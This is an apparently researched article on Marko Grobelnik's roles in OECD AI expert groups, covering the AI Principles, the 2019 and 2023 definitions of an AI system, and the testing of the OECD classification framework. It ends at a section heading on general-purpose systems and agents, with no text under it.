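# Marko Grobelnik's work in the OECD's expert groups on artificial intelligence

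## Grobelnik's roles in the OECD's expert groups since 2018

Marko Grobelnik is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, who has advised the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on AI policy since 2018. The OECD is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries that issues standards, data and policy analysis. Grobelnik has helped it with a definition of an AI system, a framework for classifying AI systems, and a way of defining and tracking the harm they cause. All this work relates to the OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

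Grobelnik co-leads the institute's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the main technical partner of the OECD AI Policy Observatory (the Observatory), a public website of AI policies, data and analysis. According to the OECD's 2022 speaker biography *Marko Grobelnik*, he has worked on more than 70 EU-funded research projects, runs the company Quintelligence, and became Slovenia's Digital Champion at the European Commission in 2016, in effect the country's ambassador for digital matters. He also co-founded IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. *The COVID-19 pandemic has created a new reality*, an interview with him on the Slovenian government's website GOV.SI, dates the centre's founding to 2020.

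### How the AI Principles came about

An OECD standard usually begins in a committee of government delegates. If the subject is technical, the committee may ask outside experts to work out what the text should cover and what its main terms should mean. Delegates then negotiate the wording and consult other OECD bodies. Finally, the Council, the OECD's highest decision-making body, adopts the text. Experts therefore have the most influence early in the process, and they do not vote on adoption.

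The AI Principles, formally the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), followed this route in a year. The Recommendation's background note gives the dates, starting in May 2018, when the committee responsible for digital policy agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people joined the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, the last time at the World Government Summit. The committee approved a draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, weeks after the experts finished, which suggests that delegates worked closely from the experts' paper. Ministers meeting as the Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. Forty-two countries initially adhered to it, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). In June the leaders of the G20, the group of large economies,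 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister, chaired the 2018 expert group. The OECD's list of members includes delegates from 23 countries and the European Commission, as well as trade unionists, privacy campaigners, and staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of the countries, such as Singapore, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, were not OECD members. Most countries sent officials, but Japan and New Zealand sent academics, and Slovenia sent Grobelnik, a working researcher.

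The Recommendation has two halves. Five principles apply to everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being:** AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality.
- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy:** AI actors should respect these throughout a system's life and keep room for human oversight.
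- **Transparency and explainability:** people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its output.
- **Robustness, security and safety:** systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
- **Accountability:** those responsible for a system should answer for how it works, keep its data and decisions traceable, and manage its risks.

Five recommendations concern what governments should do:

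- **Research and development:** invest in trustworthy AI, including open tools and datasets.
- **An AI-enabling ecosystem:** widen access to data, computing power and networks.
- **Governance and policy:** let developers test systems in controlled settings, and adapt existing rules where needed.
- **Skills and jobs:** train people to use AI and support workers whom it displaces.
- **International co-operation:** share knowledge, and develop common technical standards and comparable statistics.

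An OECD Recommendation is a political commitment that imposes no legal duty, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. An OECD Decision, by contrast, is legally binding on every member that does not abstain. Follow-up on the Recommendation consists of the committee's reports to the Council on implementation, which are due within five years of a revision and at least every ten years after that.

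The Principles can have a practical effect only through national policy, and the evidence that they have had one is suggestive at best. According to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, by May 2023 governments in more than 70 jurisdictions had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives in line with the Principles. The number of jurisdictions is well above the number of adherents, so some of those policies came from places that had never signed up. Many policies are therefore compatible with the Principles, but the count doesn't measure how many of them the Principles caused.

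The Council has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. The revision of 3 May 2024 was broader, and much of it responded to generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. Ministers added language on misinformation, environmental sustainability, misuse, and uses outside a system's intended purpose. They also asked for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. They specified what information AI actors should disclose and called on governments to make their rules work together across borders. They also moved traceability and risk management under the accountability principle.

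The number of adherents to the OECD Recommendation on AI has grown slowly. *AI Watch*, an AI regulation tracker by the law firm White & Case, counted 46 governments as of July 2021. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, becoming one of ten adherents from outside the OECD, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025). With the OECD's 38 members, the total is 48, the most recent figure available.

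Grobelnik has emphasized this breadth of agreement, calling the OECD's definition "the only AI definition politically approved by 44 countries" in *AI Regulation*, a slide deck from around the end of 2021. This claim was defensible, although the number was a little out of date. The Principles are not, however, the only AI document on which governments have agreed. Grobelnik notes on the deck's summary slide that UNESCO adopted a text on AI and ethics in 2021. That text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, is also a non-binding agreement between governments, and UNESCO has several times as many members as the OECD. The Recommendation does not try to set a single definition of AI, so it does not contradict Grobelnik's claim. Another such document is the first international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024.

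### Grobelnik's posts

Grobelnik's first OECD post was as co-moderator of the "What is AI" subgroup of the 2018 expert group, with Javier Juárez Mojica, a commissioner at Mexico's Federal Telecommunications Institute. Jim Kurose of the US National Science Foundation and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA moderated a parallel subgroup on the life cycle of AI systems. The two subgroups covered the main subjects of the expert group's final paper, which, as the OECD summarises it, presents a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life cycle.

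His second role was in the OECD Network of Experts on AI (ONE AI), which followed the 2018 expert group. The digital policy committee decided in July 2019 to set up the network as a standing pool of advisers who would help governments apply the Principles. It first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, with representatives from 30 countries and the European Commission. According to the OECD's meeting record (2020), Grobelnik presented initiatives to certify AI systems there, introduced the 2018 expert group's work on defining an AI system, and spoke at the launch of the Observatory as one of its data partners. By 2022 his OECD biography described him as Slovenia's representative in ONE AI. He also represented Slovenia in the Council of Europe's AI committee and in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate initiative that Slovenia and 14 other founding members had launched in 2020.

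He then became one of four co-chairs of ONE AI's expert group on AI incidents, which the OECD set up in January 2023. An AI incident is roughly an event in which an AI system leads to harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the other three co-chairs as Irina Orssich of the European Commission, Elham Tabassi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Mark Latonero of the US AI Safety Institute.

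It is unclear whether Grobelnik still holds either of the last two posts in 2026. An undated OECD page lists him as co-chair next to a notice that ONE AI is merging with GPAI's experts, so he was still in place after the two organisations announced their partnership in July 2024. The latest firmly dated evidence is the report by Perset and colleagues, which governments approved that December and the OECD published in March 2025. His OECD profile, *Marko Grobelnik's publications*, lists conference sessions but no current post. Another profile on the OECD's site describes a different Slovenian expert, Martin Marzidovšek, as representing the country at both GPAI and the OECD. Grobelnik may still have a role, since a country could nominate up to two members to each ONE AI group. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* (2026) introduces him only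 as an expert from the institute and IRCAI. It is safest to say only that he co-chaired the incidents group until at least the end of 2024.

### What the experts can decide

ONE AI is easily confused with the OECD Working Party on AI Governance (the Working Party), partly because the OECD gave the Working Party the 2018 expert group's abbreviation, AIGO. The two bodies have very different powers. The Working Party is an official OECD body, which the digital policy committee created in 2022 by promoting ONE AI's expert group on national AI policies. Governments nominate its delegates, who according to the OECD are mainly the officials in charge of AI policy in their own countries. The delegates oversee the OECD's work on AI and give it direction.

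ONE AI is informal and its members are volunteers. Under the OECD's published terms of reference, governments can nominate experts, as can four recognised stakeholder groups representing business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community. Co-chairs and the Secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, can also invite people to fill gaps in expertise. Membership lasts one year and is renewable. Each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Co-chairs are expected to spend three to five unpaid hours a month preparing and moderating meetings and presenting the results to government delegates.

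The experts cannot make decisions for the OECD, issue official guidance or represent the organisation. Within a group, the co-chairs aim for full consensus, where nobody speaks against a text, but they can settle for "rough consensus", where at least half the participants plus one agree. If the group reaches neither, the Secretariat may still use the discussion in a report, as long as it describes the disagreement neutrally.

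The incidents report shows how a draft goes from such a group to governments. OECD staff members Perset, Aranda and Rispal wrote it. The expert group reviewed versions at four meetings between February and October 2024, and the Working Party discussed it in June. GPAI's member governments discussed it at a plenary meeting in November and approved it by written procedure on 13 December. The co-chairs oversaw the work, but their approval alone was never enough to publish it.

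GPAI appears in that sequence because the structure was changing at the time. In the concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024) proposed combining its own experts and ONE AI into a single expert community under a Plenary of all member governments, which decides by consensus. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to a steering group and then to the Plenary for comment, writes the full text, and returns to the Plenary for approval. Co-chairs of expert groups sit in the Plenary as observers, so they can speak but not take part in decisions. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the expert community now has over 500 members and the partnership covers 46 countries and the European Union. The two newest members, Malta and Saudi Arabia, joined in February 2026, as GPAI (2026) reported after its ministers met in New Delhi. A country that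 wants to join must first adhere to the AI Principles, which are otherwise non-binding.

### Who wrote what

These procedures make it hard to say what any one expert contributed. The Secretariat writes the reports, and under ONE AI's terms of reference it may attribute remarks in published meeting summaries only if the speaker agrees. It records the meetings, but only its own staff have access to the recordings. Participants may not pass on the documents they receive. The acknowledgements in the incidents report credit more than 40 experts, including Grobelnik and his institute colleague Dunja Mladenić, with oral and written contributions, but do not indicate who supplied which idea. The OECD's blog post about the report, *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, thanks the four co-chairs as a group for their "guidance".

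The documents establish Grobelnik's roles much better than his influence. They show that he co-moderated the discussion of what AI is and co-chaired the group that reviewed the incident reports, but not that he wrote a particular sentence of the definition or proposed a particular criterion. The best evidence of his own views is what he has presented under his own name, chiefly his slides and talks, but these often explain an OECD text after governments had agreed on it. For instance, his account of the definition in *AI Regulation*, a later slide deck, includes a detailed diagram of how an AI system works, but the diagram is weak evidence of what he argued for in 2018.

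## How the OECD defined an AI system, and why it changed the definition

The "What is AI" subgroup, which Grobelnik co-moderated for the 2018 expert group, needed a definition that lawmakers could apply and engineers would accept. Such a definition is hard to write. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, contrasts definitions that compare machines with people and definitions that list what a machine can do. The lists are more precise but go out of date quickly, while the comparisons still apply as technology changes but give a court little to work with.

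*OECD AI Policy Framework & Some Thoughts on AI*, Grobelnik's slide deck from early 2025, collects several textbook definitions that have this problem. One, from 1991, defines AI as the study of making computers do things that people currently do better. By that definition, a program would stop being AI as soon as it outperformed people. Grobelnik makes a similar comparison when he informally describes AI in the slides as machines that imitate living beings. The subgroup's definition avoids the comparison. It covers "an AI system" rather than "AI" because the OECD considered a system more tangible and easier to make policy about.

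### The 2019 definition

Under the definition governments adopted in 2019, an AI system is a machine-based system that can, for a set of human-defined objectives, make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual ...". A second sentence adds that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

*Scoping the OECD AI Principles* (2019), the expert group's final report, gives a longer definition that also describes how an AI system works. The system perceives an environment through input from machines or people, turns those perceptions into a model, either automatically or manually, and uses the model to "formulate options for outcomes". Grobelnik's slides give this longer definition as the 2019 one, but governments left the three steps out of the Recommendation.

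Much of the OECD's definition comes from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The book's central concept is the agent, which perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two texts and found the OECD's AI system almost identical to the textbook's agent. The expert group acknowledged in its report that it had drawn on the textbook. Russell later joined ONE AI, according to his OECD profile page. Borrowing from a book that most AI researchers had studied was a sensible way to win over engineers, but it did not guarantee that the definition would work as law.

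### The diagram behind the definition

The scoping report illustrates the definition with a diagram, and Grobelnik's slides contain a detailed version with 15 numbered labels. A chess program can illustrate what the parts do.

The *environment* is whatever the system observes and affects, in this case the board. It can change without the system acting, as when the opponent moves. Grobelnik cites chess as an environment that a system can observe completely, whereas physical and social environments are usually too complex for that. *Sensors* supply the raw data. They can be machines, such as a camera above the board, or people, such as an assistant who types in the opponent's moves. *Actuators* apply the result to the environment, and they can also be machines or people. A robot arm might move the piece, or a player might read the recommended move from a screen and make it.

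The OECD calls the part of an AI system between its sensors and actuators the operational logic. It starts with *model construction*, the building of a model from data, human expertise or both. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, while DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned to judge positions by playing against itself. The resulting *model* can be a set of rules or a mathematical function, and people can't always understand it. In a chess program, the model includes the legal moves and a way of estimating how good a position is.

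*Model interpretation* then applies the model to the current position to produce a recommendation. A chess program typically does this by searching possible sequences of moves and picking the most promising. This step can matter more than the model. The rules that engineers gave Deep Blue defined which moves were legal, but its good moves came largely from looking ahead, as the OECD's *What is AI?* (2024) points out.

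The diagram also includes an *objective*, here winning the game, and a *performance measure*, which tracks how well the system is doing. Grobelnik's version shows both twice, once for building the model and once for using it. While building a chess program, engineers might measure the share of test games it wins. During a game, the program might instead score the position each move leads to.

A thermostat fits the diagram well. Its environment is a room, its sensor is a thermometer, and its actuator is the switch on the boiler. The objective is a target temperature, and the gap between that target and the actual temperature can serve as the performance measure. The model is a rule, constructed by hand by an engineer, that turns the heating on when the room is too cold. Grobelnik's slide gives rules as an example of a model. Interpretation means comparing the thermometer reading with the target.

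Few engineers would call a thermostat AI. *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring* (2026), a medical review, classifies devices that adjust a patient's oxygen supply according to fixed thresholds as non-AI because they do not learn. Requiring a system to learn would exclude the thermostat, but it would probably also exclude Deep Blue, which the OECD treats as AI. The diagram is therefore useful for describing how an AI system is organised, but not for deciding whether something is one.

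The diagram omits how a system changes over time, which the same report covers with a *lifecycle*. The original wording, which White & Case quotes, has four phases:

1. Design, data and models, which includes planning, collecting and processing data, and building the model.
2. Verification and validation, or checking that the system works as intended.
3. Deployment.
4. Operation and monitoring.

Developers often move back and forth between these phases, and an operator can retire a system at any point during the last phase. The lifecycle matters for the AI Principles because different people are often responsible for different phases. A company that trains a credit-scoring model, for example, may have little control over how a bank uses it.

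### What changed in 2023

In 2023, OECD countries decided to update the definition before finishing a report on how governments had implemented the Principles. The OECD's post *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained* (2023) says the OECD changed the definition to keep it technically accurate as generative AI spread and to match rules that the European Union, Japan and others were drafting. Grobelnik's slides date the new text to 16 October, a few weeks before the Council adopted it.

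| Part of the definition | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
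| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The change to *objectives* is the most substantial. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly into the system, but many systems pursue objectives that nobody has written down. The OECD's first example is a self-driving car programmed to follow traffic rules. The rules exist to protect lives, but that purpose isn't in the program. Its other example is ChatGPT, which acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer.

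The OECD removed "human-defined" from the definition, but it argues that a system's objectives, even implicit ones, can always be traced back to a person who started the system's development. It makes this argument in its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system*, published in March 2024, and also sets out the memorandum's main points in *What is AI?*. The OECD accepts, however, that the engineers may not know which objectives a system has picked up from its training data.

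"Infers" replaced the vaguer "make". In the OECD's example, an image-recognition system receives the pixels of a picture, passes them through a neural network and produces a label for the object shown. Engineers normally use "inference" for this step, in which a finished system turns input into output. The memorandum also uses it for building the model from data. The new wording restores some of the mechanism that governments had left out in 2019, but it uses a familiar engineering term in an unfamiliar way.

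Adding "content" made it clear that the definition covers generative AI. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because contrasting "real" with "virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real. A virtual environment, such as a computer game, responds to a system's actions and gives it input.

*Adaptiveness* refers to systems that keep changing after release, such as speech recognition that adjusts to its user's voice. The results of a safety test at deployment may no longer hold once such a system has changed, so regulators would need assurances about every future version, which the OECD calls a considerably harder problem. It suggests building automated tests into the adaptation process, but expects these to help only to some extent. The OECD also rewrote the sentence on autonomy, because readers could take "varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy goes up and down,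 rather than that some systems have more autonomy than others.

### Why the OECD draws no sharp line

According to the OECD's 2024 post, there is "no clear red line but a continuum of features" between AI and non-AI systems. One reason is that people's sense of what counts as AI keeps shifting. Optical character recognition, which turns images of text into editable text, was once widely considered AI. Much of the public no longer considers it AI, although it still uses textbook AI methods.

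Another reason is that the apparent intelligence of different systems can come from different sources. With machine learning, much of it arises while the system is being built, as training finds patterns that no engineer specified. In a symbolic system, which works with explicit facts and rules, people may supply the knowledge and the system reasons with it. Deep Blue learned little but reasoned a great deal, while an image classifier does roughly the opposite. Making either learning or reasoning a requirement would exclude some systems that researchers have long called AI.

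This argument is probably Grobelnik's, at least in part. *Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) cites a 2024 work by him on how definitions distinguish a thing from similar things, which is most likely this post. The evidence that he helped write the 2023 post on the update is weaker. The Living Library, an online digest, credits that post to Russell but may have listed only the first author. Both posts, like Grobelnik's slides, came after governments had approved the wording.

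### Objections to the definition

The OECD has dealt with one objection completely. O'Shaughnessy pointed out in 2022 that the original definition listed only predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and so arguably excluded systems that generate content. The EU's draft AI law, which was based on the OECD's definition, already included the word "content". The OECD added it in 2023, apparently following the EU, while maintaining that content is technically a subset of the outputs already listed.

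A more persistent complaint is that the definition covers too much ordinary software. New York City had a similar problem with the term "automated decision systems". A task force began work on the city's use of them in 2017, and one agency objected that the proposed definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its 18-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal to defining which systems needed oversight. Members of the Open Source Initiative's forum debated the OECD's wording in *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*. One argued that the label had always been vague, and that any definition precise enough to settle the matter would not reflect how people use the label.

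The OECD largely concedes the point. According to the memorandum, the definition is meant to include simple systems as well as complex ones. Simple ones can still be risky, even if it is easier to show that they are safe, and governments can add criteria to narrow the definition for a particular purpose. O'Shaughnessy also favours starting broad, despite the objection about content. A definition limited to complex systems would have missed the algorithm that UK regulators used to set students' grades in 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of exams. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, yet it raised the same concerns about bias as modern AI, and senior officials resigned over it.

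*How VADER is your AI?* (2024) disagrees, noting that standard classifications of computing clearly separate AI from other information technology. But those classifications sort academic disciplines and do not settle how a regulator should treat a particular program.

The OECD's reply is adequate for a non-binding Recommendation, but less so for a law that imposes duties on those within its scope. Tomić and Štimac argue that the EU AI Act's definition, which closely follows the OECD's, establishes what regulators have authority over but not what they should look for. They would have regulators look at the decision model, the data and the interface, which persist as technology changes. This would help regulators decide what to examine in an AI system, but it would do little to narrow the Act's scope, since a payroll program also has decision rules, data and an interface.

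The strongest criticism concerns the boundary between a model and a system. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and traced most official definitions back to the OECD. They found that the OECD's use of "model" had changed. In 2019, a model was a representation of the system's environment, as a map represents a city. In the 2024 memorandum, the OECD also used the word for a system's core component and for any function that turns inputs into outputs, and acknowledged that people interpret the word differently.

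The distinction between a model and a system matters because the EU AI Act gives their providers different duties. It can also matter in court. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of the chatbot app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because it found that the app's own components had elicited the material.

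Sun and colleagues propose that "model" should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and that "system" should mean one or more models plus an interface and whatever connects them. For a chatbot, the numerical weights learned in training would belong to the model, whereas the operator's standing instructions and any database the chatbot consults would belong only to the system. This distinction is much clearer than the memorandum's, but it is designed for neural networks and would not settle which parts of Deep Blue are its model. It also leaves the OECD's definition of an AI system mostly intact. That definition does not contain the word "model", and Sun and colleagues, who mainly criticize the OECD's explanations, use a shortened version of it themselves.

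### Which laws use the definition

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses nearly all the OECD's 2023 wording, with two notable differences. Its phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" makes it clear that a system need not adapt to qualify. It also keeps the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had just dropped as ambiguous.

The larger difference is in a recital, one of the non-binding passages that explain the Act. There, the EU tries to separate AI from simpler software, which the OECD declined to do. An AI system's ability to infer must go beyond "basic data processing", and the Act does not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". That should exclude an ordinary thermostat. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) cites a legal commentator who considers it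 an open question whether the Act covers more complex rule-based systems, and who argues that it should, because they can be just as opaque as other AI. A program with thousands of handwritten rules could therefore count as an AI system under the OECD's definition while its status under the Act remains disputed.

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's AI convention is closer to the OECD's definition, keeping its two sentences almost word for word. The main change is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment. The article has no equivalent to the EU's exclusion of human-defined rules.

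Grobelnik's slides list the EU, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) among the adopters of the 2023 definition. According to Sun and colleagues, however, NIST adapted the definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the OECD's 2019 text and an international technical standard. The OECD's *OECD AI Principles overview* is worded more carefully, and lists the United States and the United Nations among those that use the definition in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance. Usage within the UN system is not uniform. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD but its definition of AI from UNESCO, which refers to processing information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour".

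## Classifying AI systems and linking principles to measurable properties

The definition of an AI system sets out what the AI Principles apply to, but not how to tell whether a system meets them. Legal texts use abstract terms such as fairness, but engineers can measure only technical properties such as error rates. In a talk in Oslo in January 2025, Grobelnik listed this "semantic gap" between law and technology among the lessons of AI policymaking at the OECD.

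Suppose, for example, that a law requires a bank to treat two groups of loan applicants fairly. An engineer could check whether the bank approves the same share of each group, or whether it wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group and wrongly accepts the same share of bad ones. If one group repays more often than the other, no useful model can pass both tests. Someone has to decide which test the law means, because measurement can't settle that.

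### Grobelnik's scheme

A diagram in Grobelnik's slides shows the gap between normative systems, such as laws and principles, at the top and technical AI systems at the bottom. Connecting the two requires linking the abstract concepts in laws and principles to indicators that engineers can measure. The same slide appears in his earlier deck, *AI Regulation*, so he was probably presenting the idea before the OECD published its classification framework in 2022.

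To close the gap, he starts from the OECD's diagram of an AI system, which shows sensors, operational logic and actuators. On one slide he attaches high-level principles to the diagram, including transparency, robustness, accountability and human-centred values. On another he adds three sources of bias: perception bias, technical bias and activation bias. He does not define them, but they fit the three main parts of the system.

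In the bank's case, perception bias could arise because its records cover only people who received loans. Technical bias could arise if the model gives too much weight to an applicant's postcode. Activation bias could arise if staff overrule the model more often for some applicants than for others. The first problem calls for better data, the second for a different model and the third for new rules for staff. The scheme therefore helps find where a problem starts, but it doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

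### The 2022 framework

The OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems is a more detailed attempt to link principles to properties. The person using it answers a series of questions about a system, often by choosing from a fixed list. In its report on the framework, the OECD (2022) explains which of the AI Principles each group of answers bears on. There are 37 criteria in five dimensions:

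| Dimension | Sample question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | Are the users amateurs, trained practitioners or AI experts? | Accountability, transparency and safety |
| Economic Context | Would a disruption affect essential services? | Security and robustness |
| Data & Input | Do the data identify individuals? | Privacy and bias |
| AI Model | Does the model use human-written rules, data or both? | Explainability |
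| Task & Output | How far can the system act without a person? | Human rights and accountability |

The last question has four possible answers. A system with no autonomy produces output that a person can use or ignore. A system with low autonomy acts if a person agrees, and one with medium autonomy acts unless a person vetoes the action. A system with high autonomy acts without human involvement.

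Two of the five dimensions concern a system's surroundings rather than its technology, because the dangers of a technology depend on where it is used. *The OECD Framework for Classifying AI Systems*, a post published on the Observatory before the launch, gives the example of facial recognition, which makes phones more secure but can threaten human rights in other uses.

Grobelnik's 2025 slides overstate how measurable the framework is when they describe its sub-dimensions as "equipped with measurable indicators". The OECD notes that objective and consistent information may be unavailable for 13 of the 37 criteria, including data quality. For human rights, the user ticks which rights a system might affect, which restates the principle without measuring anything. The OECD acknowledged the problem and planned to look for metrics or proxies for subjective criteria such as the effects on rights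 and well-being.

More specialised versions of the framework can include properties that are easier to measure. In 2022, two UK health bodies, the medicines regulator MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, were adapting the framework to help sort technologies for assessment. The OECD's launch presentation, *Enabling effective AI policies* (2022), reports that an independent review ranked the framework the most complete of 21 candidates for this purpose. The items listed for the health version include performance in different groups, which is relevant to fairness and which an engineer can test directly.

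### How the experts made and tested it

Grobelnik co-chaired the ONE AI working group behind the framework. The report's acknowledgements name two other co-chairs, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. The membership list adds a fourth, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German engineering association VDE. Karine Perset of the OECD led the drafting, but the acknowledgements also credit Grobelnik, Murdick and Clark, among others, with researching and drafting key sections. This is unusually direct evidence that Grobelnik wrote part of an OECD text, though not of which part he wrote.

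The group had more than 60 members, worked by consensus and began meeting in February 2020. The OECD's consultation draft (2021) had four dimensions: context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. It listed human rights and well-being under context, with well-being optional. The final version split context into People & Planet and Economic Context, and placed people at the centre of the framework.

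According to *What do AI systems and cows have in common?*, the project leaders' account of the launch, Grobelnik attributed this change at the event to the public consultation, in which most contributors wanted a more explicit focus on people. *OECD Classification Framework: Lessons Learned* (2021), notes from CSET's early testing, had already recommended adding users to the main diagram to encourage human-centred design. The notes also proposed asking whether a system's decisions could be reversed, and the final framework includes that option.

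The OECD's launch slides mention more than 850 "comments & survey responses" from May and June 2021. But according to the report, about 700 of the surveys were incomplete, and only 151 people fully classified one of the seven example systems. Another 18 classified a system of their own choice.

CSET had seen a similar problem in its early test, in which 38 people recruited online each classified three systems. People who gave up after reading the OECD framework accounted for 48% of incomplete responses, compared with 10% for those who gave up after reading simpler alternatives. The OECD framework was evidently demanding, even in the shortened form that CSET used.

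Catherine Aiken of CSET then ran a larger experiment to test whether non-experts would classify systems consistently. *Classifying AI Systems* (2021) reports that 361 people in the United States made 1,831 classifications using four frameworks. One was a nine-question subset of the OECD's draft, and the other three covered only a system's autonomy and impact. Participants read short descriptions of real systems, such as a missile defence system and a program that finds icebergs in satellite images.

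Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65% of participants gave the same answer, and as accurate if at least 65% matched the experts' answer. With the OECD subset, 51% of classifications were consistent and 48% were accurate. Participants did better on a system's context than on its data or model, and worst on autonomy. They agreed about the autonomy of only one of the seven systems, a program that predicts drug interactions. For that system, 76% chose medium, while the experts had chosen low.

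Clearer labels may make answers more consistent. One of the simpler frameworks replaced high, medium and low autonomy with "action", "decision" and "perception", according to what the system does without a person. It produced more consistent answers than the other two, but on autonomy and impact alone, it and the OECD subset did about equally well, at 44% and 43%.

These results are a poor guide to how well regulators would classify AI systems. Only 11 US government officials answered a separate version of the survey, too few for Aiken to report their results. A regulator could also demand technical documents that Aiken's participants never saw. Even the experts sometimes disagreed, which is why Aiken considered accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

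The OECD's own survey produced a similar pattern. Average agreement ranged from 85% on whether personal data were identifiable to 52% on data quality, although the first question had two possible answers and the second had three. The OECD concluded that respondents were significantly better at classifying People & Planet and Economic Context than the technical dimensions. The difference was modest, as a simple average of the published figures gives about 70% for those two dimensions and 65% for the other three. Some systems had very few respondents, and only seven people completed the survey for the iceberg detector.

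The OECD reworded several questions and flagged many of the problematic criteria. It did not flag autonomy, although agreement on it averaged only 56%. Leaving autonomy out would have been hard to justify, since it largely determines whether a person can stop a mistake. But a regulator should not rely on one person's answer about a system's autonomy.

### Credit scoring and GPT-3

Grobelnik's 2025 slides reuse two examples from the OECD's launch presentation. One is a system that recommends whether a bank should lend to someone. The other is GPT-3, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in 2020. The report classifies both in full, treating GPT-3 as a tool for creative writing:

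| Criterion | Credit scoring | GPT-3 for creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Amateurs (bank employees) | Amateurs |
| Can people opt out? | No | Yes |
| Sector | Finance | Information and communication |
| Critical function? | Yes | No |
| Data | Expert rules, personal details, payment records | Very large collection of text and code, mostly in English |
| Model type | Hybrid of rules and statistics | Statistical |
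| Autonomy | Low in the report, medium in the slides | Low |

The credit-scoring profile shows how the framework is supposed to work. Applicants cannot opt out, the data identify them, and the outcome may affect their right to equal treatment. Together, these answers suggest that a regulator should ask for an explanation of each decision and a way to challenge it. The profile doesn't establish whether the system is fair, and it lacks two of the most relevant answers. The report lists the quality of the data as unknown and the model's explainability as dependent on context.

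The experts' own answers also vary. The report and the slides came out in the same month but give different levels of autonomy for the credit-scoring system. The report classifies credit scoring as a critical function, but the experts in Aiken's study did not. The report also puts the system under human language technologies, an odd choice for a program that mainly predicts repayment from structured records.

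GPT-3 poses a more basic problem because a general-purpose model needs a separate classification for each use. Grobelnik warns on his slide that "nearly all responses depend on the specific application context" and mentions medical advice, content filtering and creative writing as possible uses. If a company used GPT-3 to give medical advice, the sector would become healthcare, patients would be among the people affected, and the function might well be critical, even though the model and its training data could stay the same.

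This also divides the necessary knowledge between companies. The developer may not know what customers will do with the model, and a customer may know little about the training data. The OECD concluded from its survey that the framework suits specific applications better than generic systems. It suggested estimating a system's generality by combining three criteria: the scale of its data, how far users can customise the model, and whether it combines several tasks. However, the OECD expected reliable information on all three to be scarce.

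GPT-3's level of autonomy is debatable. The slides describe it as low because a person must decide whether to use the generated text. Under the framework's definitions, this is closer to no autonomy, since the system cannot act on its output. If a developer connected the same model to an email account and let it send messages, its autonomy could be high.

### General-purpose systems and agents since 2022

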